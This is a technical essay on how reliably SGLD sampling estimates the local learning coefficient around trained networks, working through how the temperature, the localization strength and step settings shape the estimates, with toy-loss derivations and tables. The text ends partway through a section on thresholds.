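# How reliable is stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling for exploring the low-loss region around a trained neural network?

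## What does Langevin sampling measure around a trained network?

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm that randomly samples a neural network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its data, and then adds random noise. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) proposed SGLD for Bayesian statistics on datasets too large to process in full at every step.

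More recently, researchers have used Langevin sampling for a narrower purpose. They start it at the weights of a trained network, keep it close to them, and record how the loss responds. The best-known measure obtained this way is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced to measure a trained network's complexity. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks track the LLC over training. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reports that changes in the LLC correspond to qualitative changes in a model's behaviour, and that researchers have applied the approach to language models with 100 million weights. Such work treats the output of a noisy algorithm as a fact about the geometry of the loss. Judging when that is reasonable requires knowing exactly what the algorithm computes.

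The practical question is how far a trained network's weights, $w^*$, can move before the loss rises, and in how many independent ways. A toy network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the same output if $a$ is doubled and $b$ is halved. The pair can therefore move along a curve without changing the loss, while a change in the product $ab$ raises it immediately. Large networks contain many such trade-offs, most of them harder to write down, so counting the weights overstates the number of ways in which the loss can rise. Measuring the curvature at $w^*$ helps only in part, because zero curvature in some direction doesn't determine how far the loss stays low along it. Another way to find out is to run a random walk biased toward low loss.

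### The distribution and one step of the algorithm

Write $L_n(w)$ for the average loss of the weights $w$ on $n$ training examples, and $L(w)$ for the same average over the whole population from which the examples come. The theory takes the loss on an example to be minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, which covers the usual training losses. The tempered posterior is then the probability distribution

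$$p(w) \propto \exp(-n\beta L_n(w))\,\varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ is a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before looking at the data. The factor $n\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $n\beta = n$ this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior; smaller values flatten it. If two weight vectors differ in loss by $1/n\beta$, their densities differ by a factor of $e$ (prior aside), so $n\beta$ fixes how large a rise in loss has to be before it matters.

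A network has many low-loss regions besides the one where training ended. To keep the samples near $w^*$, Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centred there:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights toward their trained values. If the loss were flat everywhere, each weight would vary around its trained value with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

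SGLD draws approximate samples from this distribution. Its ancestor is a process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion, in which a point drifts towards higher probability while random noise jostles it. Under fairly mild assumptions, the diffusion has the target as its stationary distribution: once its position follows the target, it goes on doing so. A computer cannot run continuous time, so SGLD takes steps of finite size $\epsilon$, and it estimates the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase of the loss) from a small random batch of examples instead of all $n$. The update is

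$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi,$$

with $\xi$ a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

One set of runs by Lau and colleagues gives a feel for the sizes. The networks had about a million weights and were "deep linear", meaning that they multiply matrices together with no nonlinear function in between. The settings were $n = 10^6$, a batch of 500 examples, $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 5 \times 10^{-8}$, with $n\beta = n/\log n$, or about 72,400. A step goes as follows:

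1. Draw 500 examples, compute their average loss at the current weights, and store that loss.
2. Compute the gradient of this batch loss, multiply it by $\epsilon n\beta/2 \approx 0.0018$, and subtract the result from the weights.
3. Move each weight back towards its trained value by $\epsilon\gamma/2 = 2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ of its displacement.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{\epsilon} \approx 0.00022$ to each weight.

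Steps 2 to 4 use the same starting weights and together make one move. Lau and colleagues repeated this move 50,000 times, discarded the first 90% of the chain as burn-in, and averaged the stored losses from the rest.

With these numbers, a gradient of about 0.12 in a weight moves that weight as far as a typical draw of the noise does. Where the loss slopes that steeply, the gradient soon cancels the movement caused by the noise. Along a perfectly flat direction, almost nothing opposes the noise, and the random walk carries a weight about 0.05 from its starting value over the whole run. The chain therefore spreads out along flat directions and stays narrow across steep ones, as it should if the aim is to learn where the loss stays low.

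In the original algorithm, Welling and Teh shrink the step size $\epsilon$ towards zero. They argued that the injected noise has variance $\epsilon$ while the mini-batch gradient noise contributes variance proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so for small enough steps the injected noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like the true diffusion. They also allowed for holding the step size constant once it was small enough. Chains around trained networks, however, normally run at a constant step size from the beginning, so the size of the remaining error needs checking case by case.

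### Volume, and the exponent with which it shrinks

We can make "how far and in how many ways" exact with a volume. Within a small ball around $w^*$ in which no point has lower loss, $V(\tau)$ is the volume of the weights whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\tau$. This volume shrinks as $\tau$ decreases, and the rate at which it shrinks describes the shape of the basin.

At an ordinary minimum the loss is a quadratic bowl. In suitable coordinates centred on $w^*$, the excess loss is $\tfrac12 \sum_i h_i w_i^2$ with every curvature $h_i$ positive. The region where the excess loss is below $\tau$ is an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{2\tau/h_i}$. Its volume is a constant times the product of the $d$ half-axes, so it is proportional to $\tau^{d/2}$. The curvatures affect only the constant of proportionality, so sharp and shallow bowls have the same exponent, $d/2$.

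A degenerate minimum has zero curvature in at least one direction, and the exponent can then be smaller. The general law, which Lau and colleagues adapt from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (the statistics of models with degenerate minima), is

$$V(\tau) \approx c\,\tau^{\lambda}(-\log\tau)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The integer $m$, called the multiplicity, is 1 in the simplest cases. Five losses in two weights, with areas worked out inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, show what can happen:

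| Excess loss | Area $V(\tau)$ for small $\tau$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\tau$ | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | $4\tau^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | $3.71\,\tau^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $4\tau^{1/2} + 2\tau^{1/2}\log(1/\tau)$ | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | $8\tau^{1/4} - 4\tau^{1/2}$ | 1/4 | 1 |

The ordinary bowl has $\lambda = d/2 = 1$. Making one weight irrelevant halves $\lambda$, and so does replacing both squares with fourth powers, although every direction then still raises the loss eventually. The logarithm appears when two valleys of the same order cross, as they do for $w_1^2w_2^2$. The last three losses all have a Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) that is zero at the origin, but they do not all follow the same volume law, so no calculation from curvature at the minimum could distinguish them.

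One can read $2\lambda$ as an effective number of directions in which the loss rises, though it need not be a whole number. One can also read $\lambda$ as a number of bits. When $m = 1$, halving an already small threshold shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, so specifying weights that meet the stricter threshold takes $\lambda$ more bits. Unlike the volume at a fixed threshold, $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove.

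The LLC still depends on how the network is parametrized, so a low value does not mean that the network computes a simple function. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The table has an LLC of 1/16 and the identity 1/2, because the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat around $w = 0$, where the model computes the table. They regard the example as contrived and think it possible that in real networks a low LLC does go with a simple function, but that is a conjecture.

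### From sampled losses to an estimate

Nobody can compute $V(\tau)$ directly for a large network. Sampling gets at its exponent by a short argument. Suppose $m = 1$, and ignore for a moment both the Gaussian pull and the difference between $L_n$ and $L$. If $V(\tau) = c\tau^\lambda$, the amount of weight space with excess loss between $t$ and $t + dt$ is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}dt$. The tempered posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta t}$. The excess loss of a sampled weight vector therefore follows a gamma distribution, whose mean is $\lambda/n\beta$. Multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$, which is the whole idea of the estimator:

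$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The expectation is over the tempered posterior, including its Gaussian pull. In a quadratic bowl, each of the $d$ directions adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss, so multiplying the total by $n\beta$ gives the correct LLC of $d/2$. With $n\beta$ at 72,400, an LLC of 1,000 means the samples' loss averages only 0.014 above that of the trained weights.

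The argument assumes that the power law holds at the losses the samples reach. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, supplied the rigorous version, which also deals with the randomness of the data. His aim was to approximate the marginal likelihood, the quantity by which Bayesian statisticians compare models. Its negative logarithm grows like $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$, where $w_0$ is a best possible parameter, and he showed that the average of $nL_n(w)$ over the tempered posterior has the same two leading terms when $\beta = 1/\log n$. That is where the setting $n\beta = n/\log n$ comes from. For the more general choice $\beta = \beta_0/\log n$, with $\beta_0$ any positive constant, his theorem rearranges to

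$$n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w_0)\right) = \lambda + U_n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\beta_0}{2\log n}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log n}\right),$$

where $U_n$ is a random variable with mean zero that depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset.

So the estimate converges to $\lambda$ as the data grow, but slowly. When the model can represent the true distribution exactly, $U_n$ has variance below 1. With a million examples and $\beta_0 = 1$, the random term therefore has a standard deviation of at most about $0.19\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 100$ this bound is about 1.9, or two per cent of $\lambda$, and squaring the number of examples to $10^{12}$ would reduce it only to 1.3. The random term matters little for models with large LLCs, and it vanishes at an ordinary quadratic minimum.

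The conditions of the theorem deserve more attention, since a run on a real network meets hardly any of them as written.

Watanabe restricts the weights to a compact (closed and bounded) set, whereas a Gaussian pull makes distant weights improbable without excluding them. Lau and colleagues show that the theorem carries over to the Gaussian version with some exponent $\tilde\lambda$. They conjecture that $\tilde\lambda$ equals the LLC under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same prior and also acknowledge that it departs from Watanabe's setting.

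The local version of the theorem also requires $w^*$ to minimise the population loss $L$ over the neighbourhood, with no equally good point nearby that is more degenerate. Training finds only an approximate minimum of the loss on the training data. Watanabe warns against replacing $L_n(w_0)$ with the loss at fitted weights in degenerate models, because the difference can be large. Lau and colleagues make this substitution in practice and report no harm from it in deep linear networks. Watanabe also gives a formula that doesn't need the baseline $L_n(w_0)$. The difference between the average losses $\mathbb{E}[nL_n(w)]$ at two temperatures, divided by the difference in $1/\beta$, also converges to $\lambda$.

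Finally, the expectation in the theorem is an exact integral, with no chain, step size or mini-batch. Estimating it with SGLD requires a separate reason to believe that the chain's average is close to the integral, and no existing convergence guarantee is known to cover landscapes of this kind.

The theory behind the estimate also requires the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its power series), and its fluctuations across examples to stay in proportion to its mean. The second requirement holds automatically if the model can represent the truth exactly, as it can in experiments with artificial data. For real data, Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is. They also note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an estimate may still be correct when one fails, but support for it then has to come from experiment.

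### What else comes out of the same samples

A chain's samples can also be used to measure other quantities. The one most similar to the LLC is the LLC of a single component, such as an attention head, which a language model uses to move information between positions in a text. The formula is the same, but only the component's weights move, while all other weights stay at their trained values. The result describes how much freedom that component has, given the rest of the network.

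The other common quantities are covariances, which measure whether two losses tend to rise and fall together as the weights move around the basin.

A susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity $\phi(w)$ would respond to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, mix a fraction $h$ of new data, such as computer code or legal text, into the training distribution. They define the susceptibility as the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi$ changes with $h$, divided by $n\beta$. Calculating it seems to need a second posterior, for the altered data. It does not. Differentiating $\exp(-n\beta L^h(w))$, where $L^h$ is the loss on the mixture, brings down a factor $-n\beta\,\Delta L(w)$, with $\Delta L$ the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. After allowing for the normalising constant, one finds

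$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L],$$

a covariance over samples from the original posterior. For $\phi$ Baker and colleagues take the excess loss with every weight outside a chosen component fixed, which ties the susceptibility to the LLC of that component: it is roughly the rate at which the LLC changes as the data shift. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the loss on some dataset as $\phi$ throughout.

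A Bayesian influence function estimates how much one training example affects a chosen measure of the network's behaviour, such as its loss on another example. Classical influence functions need the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist at a degenerate minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer et al., 2025) instead defines influence as minus the covariance between the loss on the training example and the chosen measure, estimated from several independent SGLD chains around $w^*$. A loss kernel is the table of such covariances between the losses on every pair of examples, so two examples count as similar when the same movements of the weights affect both losses.

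These quantities share most of the LLC's difficulties, since they rely on the same chain in the same region. Unlike the LLC, however, an influence function or a loss kernel does not depend on how accurately the loss at $w^*$ is measured, because adding a constant to a loss does not change its covariance with another loss.

### Why the number can change

The network and dataset determine a single value of the LLC, but an estimate of it also depends on the settings $n\beta$, $\gamma$, $\epsilon$, the batch size and the chain length, which affect the estimate in three different ways.

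The settings $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ define the region. They are part of the formula for the distribution, so changing them changes the answer even a perfect sampler would return. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) says that the pull set by $\gamma$ "stabilizes runs but changes the target". Two accurate estimates at different settings can disagree because they describe different neighbourhoods of the same weights.

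The sampler's error is the difference between the chain's average and the exact average for the region. Finite step sizes, noisy gradients and chains that stop too early contribute to this error. Smaller steps and longer chains would in principle remove it, if the chain converges at all.

The measured losses would be noisy even if every sampled weight vector came from exactly the right distribution. To save computing time, Lau and colleagues reuse the mini-batch losses from step 1 as measurements of $L_n(w)$. These are correct on average but vary from batch to batch. The estimator subtracts a baseline, $L_n(w^*)$, which also has to be measured, and multiplies the difference between these two nearly equal numbers by $n\beta$. With $n\beta = 72{,}400$, as in the example above, an error of 0.001 in the baseline changes $\hat\lambda$ by about 72.

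## How do temperature and the pull towards the trained weights set the region that is sampled?

Even with a perfect sampler and exact loss measurements, the LLC estimate $\hat\lambda$ depends on $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. Lau and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on $\gamma$ but omit $\gamma$ from the symbol. For two simple losses, perfect sampling gives an exact formula for $\hat\lambda$, which shows how much both settings can change the estimate.

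### Which directions count in a quadratic bowl

Start with the quadratic bowl, whose excess loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i u_i^2$, with $u_i$ the displacement from $w^*$ along the $i$-th principal axis. The pull depends only on distance, so it looks the same along these axes as along the original ones. The tempered posterior, pull included, is therefore a product of independent Gaussians,

$$p(u) \propto \prod_i \exp\left(-\tfrac12(n\beta h_i + \gamma)\,u_i^2\right),$$

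and $u_i$ has variance $1/(n\beta h_i + \gamma)$. Direction $i$ adds $\tfrac12 h_i/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$ to the average loss. Adding these up and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}.$$

Each fraction is the share of the force holding $u_i$ near zero that comes from the loss rather than the pull. It is almost 1 for a steep direction, almost 0 for a flat one, and one half for a direction with curvature $\gamma/n\beta$. So $\hat\lambda$ is half of a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds about $\gamma/n\beta$. In ridge regression, the same sum of fractions gives the effective number of parameters.

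Take a bowl with just two directions, of curvature 1 and 0.001. Its LLC is 1, whatever the settings. At $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 1$ the cutoff $\gamma/n\beta$ is 0.033, which lies between the two curvatures, and

$$\hat\lambda = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{30}{31} + \tfrac{0.03}{1.03}\right) \approx 0.50.$$

The estimate effectively omits the second direction. Raising $n\beta$ to 10,000 lowers the cutoff to 0.0001, so both directions count and $\hat\lambda$ is about 0.95. If $n\beta$ stays at 30 and $\gamma$ rises to 100, the cutoff is 3.3, above both curvatures, and $\hat\lambda$ falls to about 0.12. A perfect sampler would produce all three estimates for the same minimum, given the corresponding settings.

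In a bowl the pull can only lower the estimate, and an estimate that stays steady as $n\beta$ rises can still be wrong. Suppose the second curvature is $10^{-6}$ instead of 0.001, with $\gamma = 1$. Raising $n\beta$ from 100 to 10,000 then moves $\hat\lambda$ only from 0.495 to 0.505, which looks like convergence to one half. The true value is still 1, but the estimate would start to rise towards it only when $n\beta$ approached a million.

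The formula also shows that the estimate depends on the choice of coordinates, although the LLC itself doesn't. In the toy network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function. Both have $\lambda = \tfrac12$, since the loss rises in only one direction. The curvature in that direction is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. At $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 100$, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of 0.19 at the first and 0.48 at the second. The estimates differ because the pull depends on distance in the raw weights, which changes when the weights are rescaled.

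A value of $\gamma$ means little until it is compared with the size of the weights. Setting $\gamma = 1$ lets each weight in a flat direction vary with a standard deviation of 1, whereas a common way to initialise a layer with 1,000 inputs gives its weights a standard deviation of about 0.03. Keeping displacements to that scale by the pull alone would take a $\gamma$ of about 1,000, and by the formula every direction with curvature well below $1{,}000/n\beta$ would then drop out of the count.

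### A degenerate minimum that converges slowly

At a bowl-shaped minimum, the estimate approaches $\lambda$ quickly once $n\beta$ is large enough, but this can fail at a degenerate minimum. For example, the excess loss $u^2v^2$ is zero along both axes and has $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and multiplicity 2. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) gives the exact estimate for this loss under a Gaussian pull centred on the origin. The paper is a single-author preprint and discloses that generative AI helped with the derivations, so the algebra is worth rechecking.

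Hold $u$ fixed. The loss is then quadratic in $v$ with curvature $2u^2$, so $v$ is Gaussian with variance $1/(2n\beta u^2 + \gamma)$. Integrating over $v$ and then over $u$ gives the normalising constant

$$Z = \iint e^{-n\beta u^2v^2 - \gamma(u^2+v^2)/2}\,du\,dv = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n\beta}}\;e^{z}K_0(z), \qquad z = \frac{\gamma^2}{8n\beta},$$

where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that grows like a logarithm as its argument goes to zero. Differentiating $\log Z$ with respect to $n\beta$ brings down minus the average loss, and $K_0' = -K_1$, where $K_1$ is the next function in the same family. Hence

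$$\hat\lambda = -n\beta\,\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial(n\beta)} = \frac12 - z\left(\frac{K_1(z)}{K_0(z)} - 1\right).$$

For small $z$, $K_1(z)$ is close to $1/z$ and $K_0(z)$ to $\log(2/z) - 0.577$, which leaves

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac12 - \frac1A, \qquad A = \log\frac{16\,n\beta}{\gamma^2} - 0.577.$$

This agrees with Cai's result after converting the paper's radius $h$ to $\gamma = 1/h^2$. At the opposite extreme, where the pull is very strong, $u$ and $v$ are nearly independent with variance $1/\gamma$ each, so the estimate should be about $n\beta/\gamma^2$. The exact Bessel formula reduces to this for large $z$.

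| $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Exact $\hat\lambda$ | $\tfrac12 - 1/A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.192 | 0.079 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.003 | not valid |

The short formula is accurate while $16n\beta$ is far larger than $\gamma^2$ and then fails badly, as the last two rows show. The first row matches an example in which Cai simulated chains with exact gradients and noiseless losses. Cai centred the pull at $(0.2, 0.2)$ instead of the origin, but this barely changes the expected value, which is 0.430 by numerical integration. The five trials averaged 0.398 with a reported spread of 0.042, which is compatible with the finite-temperature value and noticeably below the asymptotic value of one half.

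Convergence is slow because $A$ grows only with the logarithm of $n\beta$. With $\gamma = 1$, getting within 0.05 of the true value requires an $n\beta$ of about 54 million. Getting within 0.01 requires $A = 100$, which means an $n\beta$ of about $3 \times 10^{42}$.

The logarithm comes from the shape of the region, a cross with one arm along each axis. At distance $u$ along the horizontal arm, the loss confines $v$ to a width proportional to $1/u$, so the stretch from $u$ to $2u$ holds the same probability as the stretch from $2u$ to $4u$. Near the ends of the arms, at a distance of about $1/\sqrt\gamma$, the pull, rather than the loss, limits the weights. The shortfall in $\hat\lambda$ comes from these ends. Integration by parts, which Cai also uses, gives exactly $\hat\lambda = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\mathbb{E}[u^2]$, and large displacements dominate $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$. The ends span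 a roughly fixed number of doublings in distance, while the total number of doublings grows like $\log(n\beta/\gamma^2)$, so the ends' share of the probability shrinks like $1/\log(n\beta/\gamma^2)$.

In a bowl, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ matter only through the ratio $\gamma/n\beta$, so weakening the pull tenfold has the same effect as raising $n\beta$ tenfold. For $u^2v^2$ the combination is $\gamma^2/n\beta$, so weakening the pull tenfold has the same effect as raising $n\beta$ a hundredfold. A real network presumably has directions of both kinds, and others that neither example covers, so no single rule for offsetting a change in $\gamma$ with a change in $n\beta$ will keep the sampled region the same.

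### Extrapolating to infinite $n\beta$

The error has a known form, so it might be removable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives the approximation $\hat\lambda \approx \lambda - (m-1)/\log(n\beta)$, where $m$ is the multiplicity. It recommends estimating the LLC at several temperatures, fitting a straight line to the estimates against $1/\log(n\beta)$, and taking the intercept, which is the line's value as $n\beta$ goes to infinity. Because this derivation omits $\gamma$, the approximation is worth testing on the two losses above.

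For $u^2v^2$ with $\gamma = 1$, a line through the exact values at $n\beta = 30$ and $n\beta = 10{,}000$ has an intercept of 0.463, which is closer to the true value of one half than the better of the two estimates, 0.412. The same procedure on the bowl with curvatures 1 and 0.001 gives 1.22, but the true value is 1, the largest LLC that a minimum with two weights can have. In the bowl $m = 1$, so there is no logarithmic correction, and the estimate rises because a second direction crosses the cutoff. The extrapolation helps when the logarithm is the main source of error, but a user who doesn't know the LLC won't know whether it is.

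A single temperature already contains information about the trend. Cai's main subject is a different estimate of the LLC, $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance of the sampled losses, which needs no measurement of the loss at $w^*$. With exact sampling the two estimates obey

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log(n\beta)} = \hat\lambda - (n\beta)^2\operatorname{Var}[L_n(w)],$$

so the gap between them is the rate at which $\hat\lambda$ is still changing with temperature. In the example centred at $(0.2, 0.2)$, they are 0.430 and 0.425. The gap of 0.005 is small, although the first estimate is still 0.07 short of $\lambda$. Agreement between the two therefore rules out a rapid drift at the chosen temperature but says little about the distance left to go. In practice the variance also picks up mini-batch noise, which the user has to subtract first.

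### One model, many estimates

The pull can change an estimate for a real network far more than in the last few examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* studies networks that handle new examples correctly only long after they fit their training examples. It re-estimates the LLC of one trained model while varying only $\gamma$ and the SGLD step size. The estimates range over orders of magnitude, and at each of several step sizes they follow what the paper calls a log-linear relation with $\gamma$. The paper describes this as consistent with theory, because the volume of weights open to the sampler "grows exponentially" as the pull weakens.

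Enlarging the sampled region raises $\hat\lambda$ only if the loss is higher in the added volume. For example, if the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and is exactly flat in another, with $n\beta = 30$, reducing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.0001 enlarges the region about a hundredfold but raises $\hat\lambda$ only from 0.484 to 0.500. Almost all of the enlargement is along the flat direction, where the loss does not change. In a quadratic bowl, $\hat\lambda$ can never exceed half the number of directions that are not flat.

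The formulas for exact sampling suggest other explanations. If $\gamma$ is much larger than $n\beta h_i$ in every direction, the effective-dimension formula reduces to

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\sum_i h_i.$$

A tenfold stronger pull then gives a tenfold smaller estimate, so a log-log plot of the estimate against the pull is a straight line of slope −1. In this regime the estimate measures the total curvature of the bowl and contains no information about how the volume shrinks. For $u^2v^2$, the slope is −2 when the pull is strong and close to 0 when it is weak.

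A straight line can also arise at more moderate values of $\gamma$ if the curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude. Suppose the number of directions with curvature above $h$ is proportional to $h^{-s}$, for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Replacing the sum by an integral gives $\hat\lambda \propto (n\beta/\gamma)^s$, which is a line of slope $-s$ on log-log axes. Here the estimate does reflect the number of directions, but that number keeps growing as $\gamma$ decreases, with no plateau. If each tenfold range of curvature instead contained the same number of directions, $\hat\lambda$ itself, rather than its logarithm, would fall in a straight line against $\log\gamma$.

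The slope, together with a separate measurement of the curvatures, could distinguish these cases. The sampler may also cause part of the relation. At the study's baseline settings of $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\gamma = 5$, the pull takes about $2/(\epsilon\gamma) = 4{,}000$ steps to affect the chain noticeably along a flat direction. A chain with 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws would be too short for that if the draws were one step apart.

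The study concludes from the sweep that theoretical and estimated LLCs are difficult to compare exactly, and that estimates should be compared with one another only at fixed settings. It keeps its own settings fixed and treats absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. Fixed settings are necessary, but they ensure only that the estimates use the same curvature cutoff, which does not guarantee a common scale. Suppose network A has 10 directions of curvature 1 and network B has 30 of curvature 0.01, with everything else exactly flat. Their LLCs are 5 and 15. At the study's baseline values of $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 5$, a perfect sampler returns 4.3 for A and 0.8 for B, which reverses their order. At $n\beta = 10{,}000$, with $\gamma$ unchanged, it returns 5.0 and 14.3.

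### Why practice departs from the theoretical temperature

In Watanabe's theorem, $\beta = 1/\log n$, so $n\beta = n/\log n$. The grokking study trained its baseline model on 40% of the 2,809 pairs of numbers modulo 53, or about 1,124 examples. The theoretical value of $n\beta$ for that many examples is about 160, but the study used 30. The theoretical value grows almost in proportion to $n$ and reaches about 72,400 for a million examples, which is about 2,400 times the value of a user who keeps $n\beta$ near 30.

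Much of the appeal of a smaller $n\beta$ is computational. The steepest direction in the bowl limits the step size, because SGLD becomes unstable there once $\epsilon$ exceeds $4/(n\beta h_{\max} + \gamma)$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. Along a flat direction the chain needs about $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ steps to forget where it started. Combining the two, it needs at least

$$\frac{n\beta h_{\max} + \gamma}{2\gamma}$$

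steps, even at the very edge of stability. With $h_{\max} = \gamma = 1$ this is about 16 steps at $n\beta = 30$ and 36,000 at $n\beta = 72{,}400$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* describes the same trade-off in words: a larger $n\beta$ makes the estimate more local and less biased, but the chain moves less and its average becomes noisier. A smaller $n\beta$ also multiplies any error in the measured losses by a smaller number.

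Lowering $\beta$ also shrinks the random term in Watanabe's formula. For 1,124 examples, the bound on the term's standard deviation falls from $0.27\sqrt\lambda$ at the theoretical temperature to $0.12\sqrt\lambda$ at $n\beta = 30$. The theorem covers only temperatures for which $\beta\log n$ stays constant as the data grow, so applying it at a fixed $n\beta$ is an extrapolation. The direction of the effect still makes sense, because a flatter distribution is less sensitive to small differences between the sample loss and the population loss.

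In some settings $n$ has no obvious value. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the theory of the LLC to agents that learn from rewards. Its tempered posterior replaces the loss $L_n$ with $G_n$, an estimate of the regret from $n$ recorded episodes. The regret is the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. An experimenter with a simulator can record as many episodes as they like. The unit of reward is also arbitrary, and doubling every reward doubles all the curvatures of the regret, which has the same effect on the sampled region as doubling $n\beta$. This rescaling doesn't change the LLC of the regret, but a value like $n\beta = 30$ selects different regions in environments with different reward scales.

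If $n\beta$ is fixed at a small value, the theorem no longer guarantees that the estimate approaches $\lambda$. With $n\beta = n/\log n$, more data bring the estimate closer to $\lambda$ by lowering the temperature. With $n\beta$ held at 30, more data only make $L_n$ a better approximation to $L$, and the estimate settles at a finite-temperature value, which would be 0.325 for $u^2v^2$ with $\gamma = 1$. In a bowl, the estimate also barely reflects directions with curvature well below $\gamma/30$.

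The user could try to recover these directions by weakening the pull, but the chain might then leave the basin. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* recommends raising $n\beta$ before adding any pull, although its baseline uses $\gamma = 5$. Raising $n\beta$ confines the weights wherever the loss eventually increases. It has no effect along a curve of exactly constant loss, such as the curve of constant $ab$ in the toy network, where only $\gamma$ keeps the samples near $w^*$.

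In a large network, samples drawn at a small $n\beta$ may also have too high a loss to count as local. With an LLC of 1,000, the samples' average excess loss was 0.014 at $n\beta = 72{,}400$; at $n\beta = 30$ it would be 33 if the power law still held. A language model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 possible next tokens has a loss of 10.8, so samples with an excess of 33 would do far worse than guessing, and the basin could not be expected to keep any of the shape it has near $w^*$ at such a high loss. Even an LLC estimate of 60 at $n\beta = 30$ means that the sampled networks' average loss is 2 above that of the trained network. In a language model, they would then give the correct next token about a seventh of the probability that the trained network does, in the geometric mean.

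## How does the choice of loss threshold or scale change what counts as the basin?

The volume $V(\tau)$ has a sharp cutoff at an excess loss of $\tau$, whereas the density of the tempered posterior falls off smoothly as $e^{-n\beta t}$, where $t$ is the excess loss. Each value of $n\beta$ still concentrates the samples on a fairly definite range of losses, and the LLC estimate describes the shape of the basin over that range.

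### From temperature to threshold

Leave out the pull for the moment, and suppose that no sampled point has a lower loss than $w^*$. The posterior's normalising constant is then the Laplace transform of the volume function:

$$Z(n\beta) = \int_0^\infty e^{-n\beta t}\,V'(t)\,dt = n\beta\int_0^\infty e^{-n\beta t}\,V(t)\,dt.$$

Here $V'(t)\,dt$ is the volume of the thin shell with excess loss between $t$ and $t+dt$, and the second form follows from integration by parts. The volume grows with $t$ while the exponential shrinks, so their product has a peak. To locate it, define the local exponent

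$$\lambda(\tau) = \frac{d\log V(\tau)}{d\log\tau},$$

which is the slope of log volume against log threshold at one particular threshold. The LLC is the value that $\lambda(\tau)$ approaches as $\tau$ goes to zero. The product $V(t)e^{-n\beta t}$ peaks where $t = \lambda(t)/n\beta$, so an inverse temperature of $n\beta$ corresponds to a threshold of about $\lambda/n\beta$.

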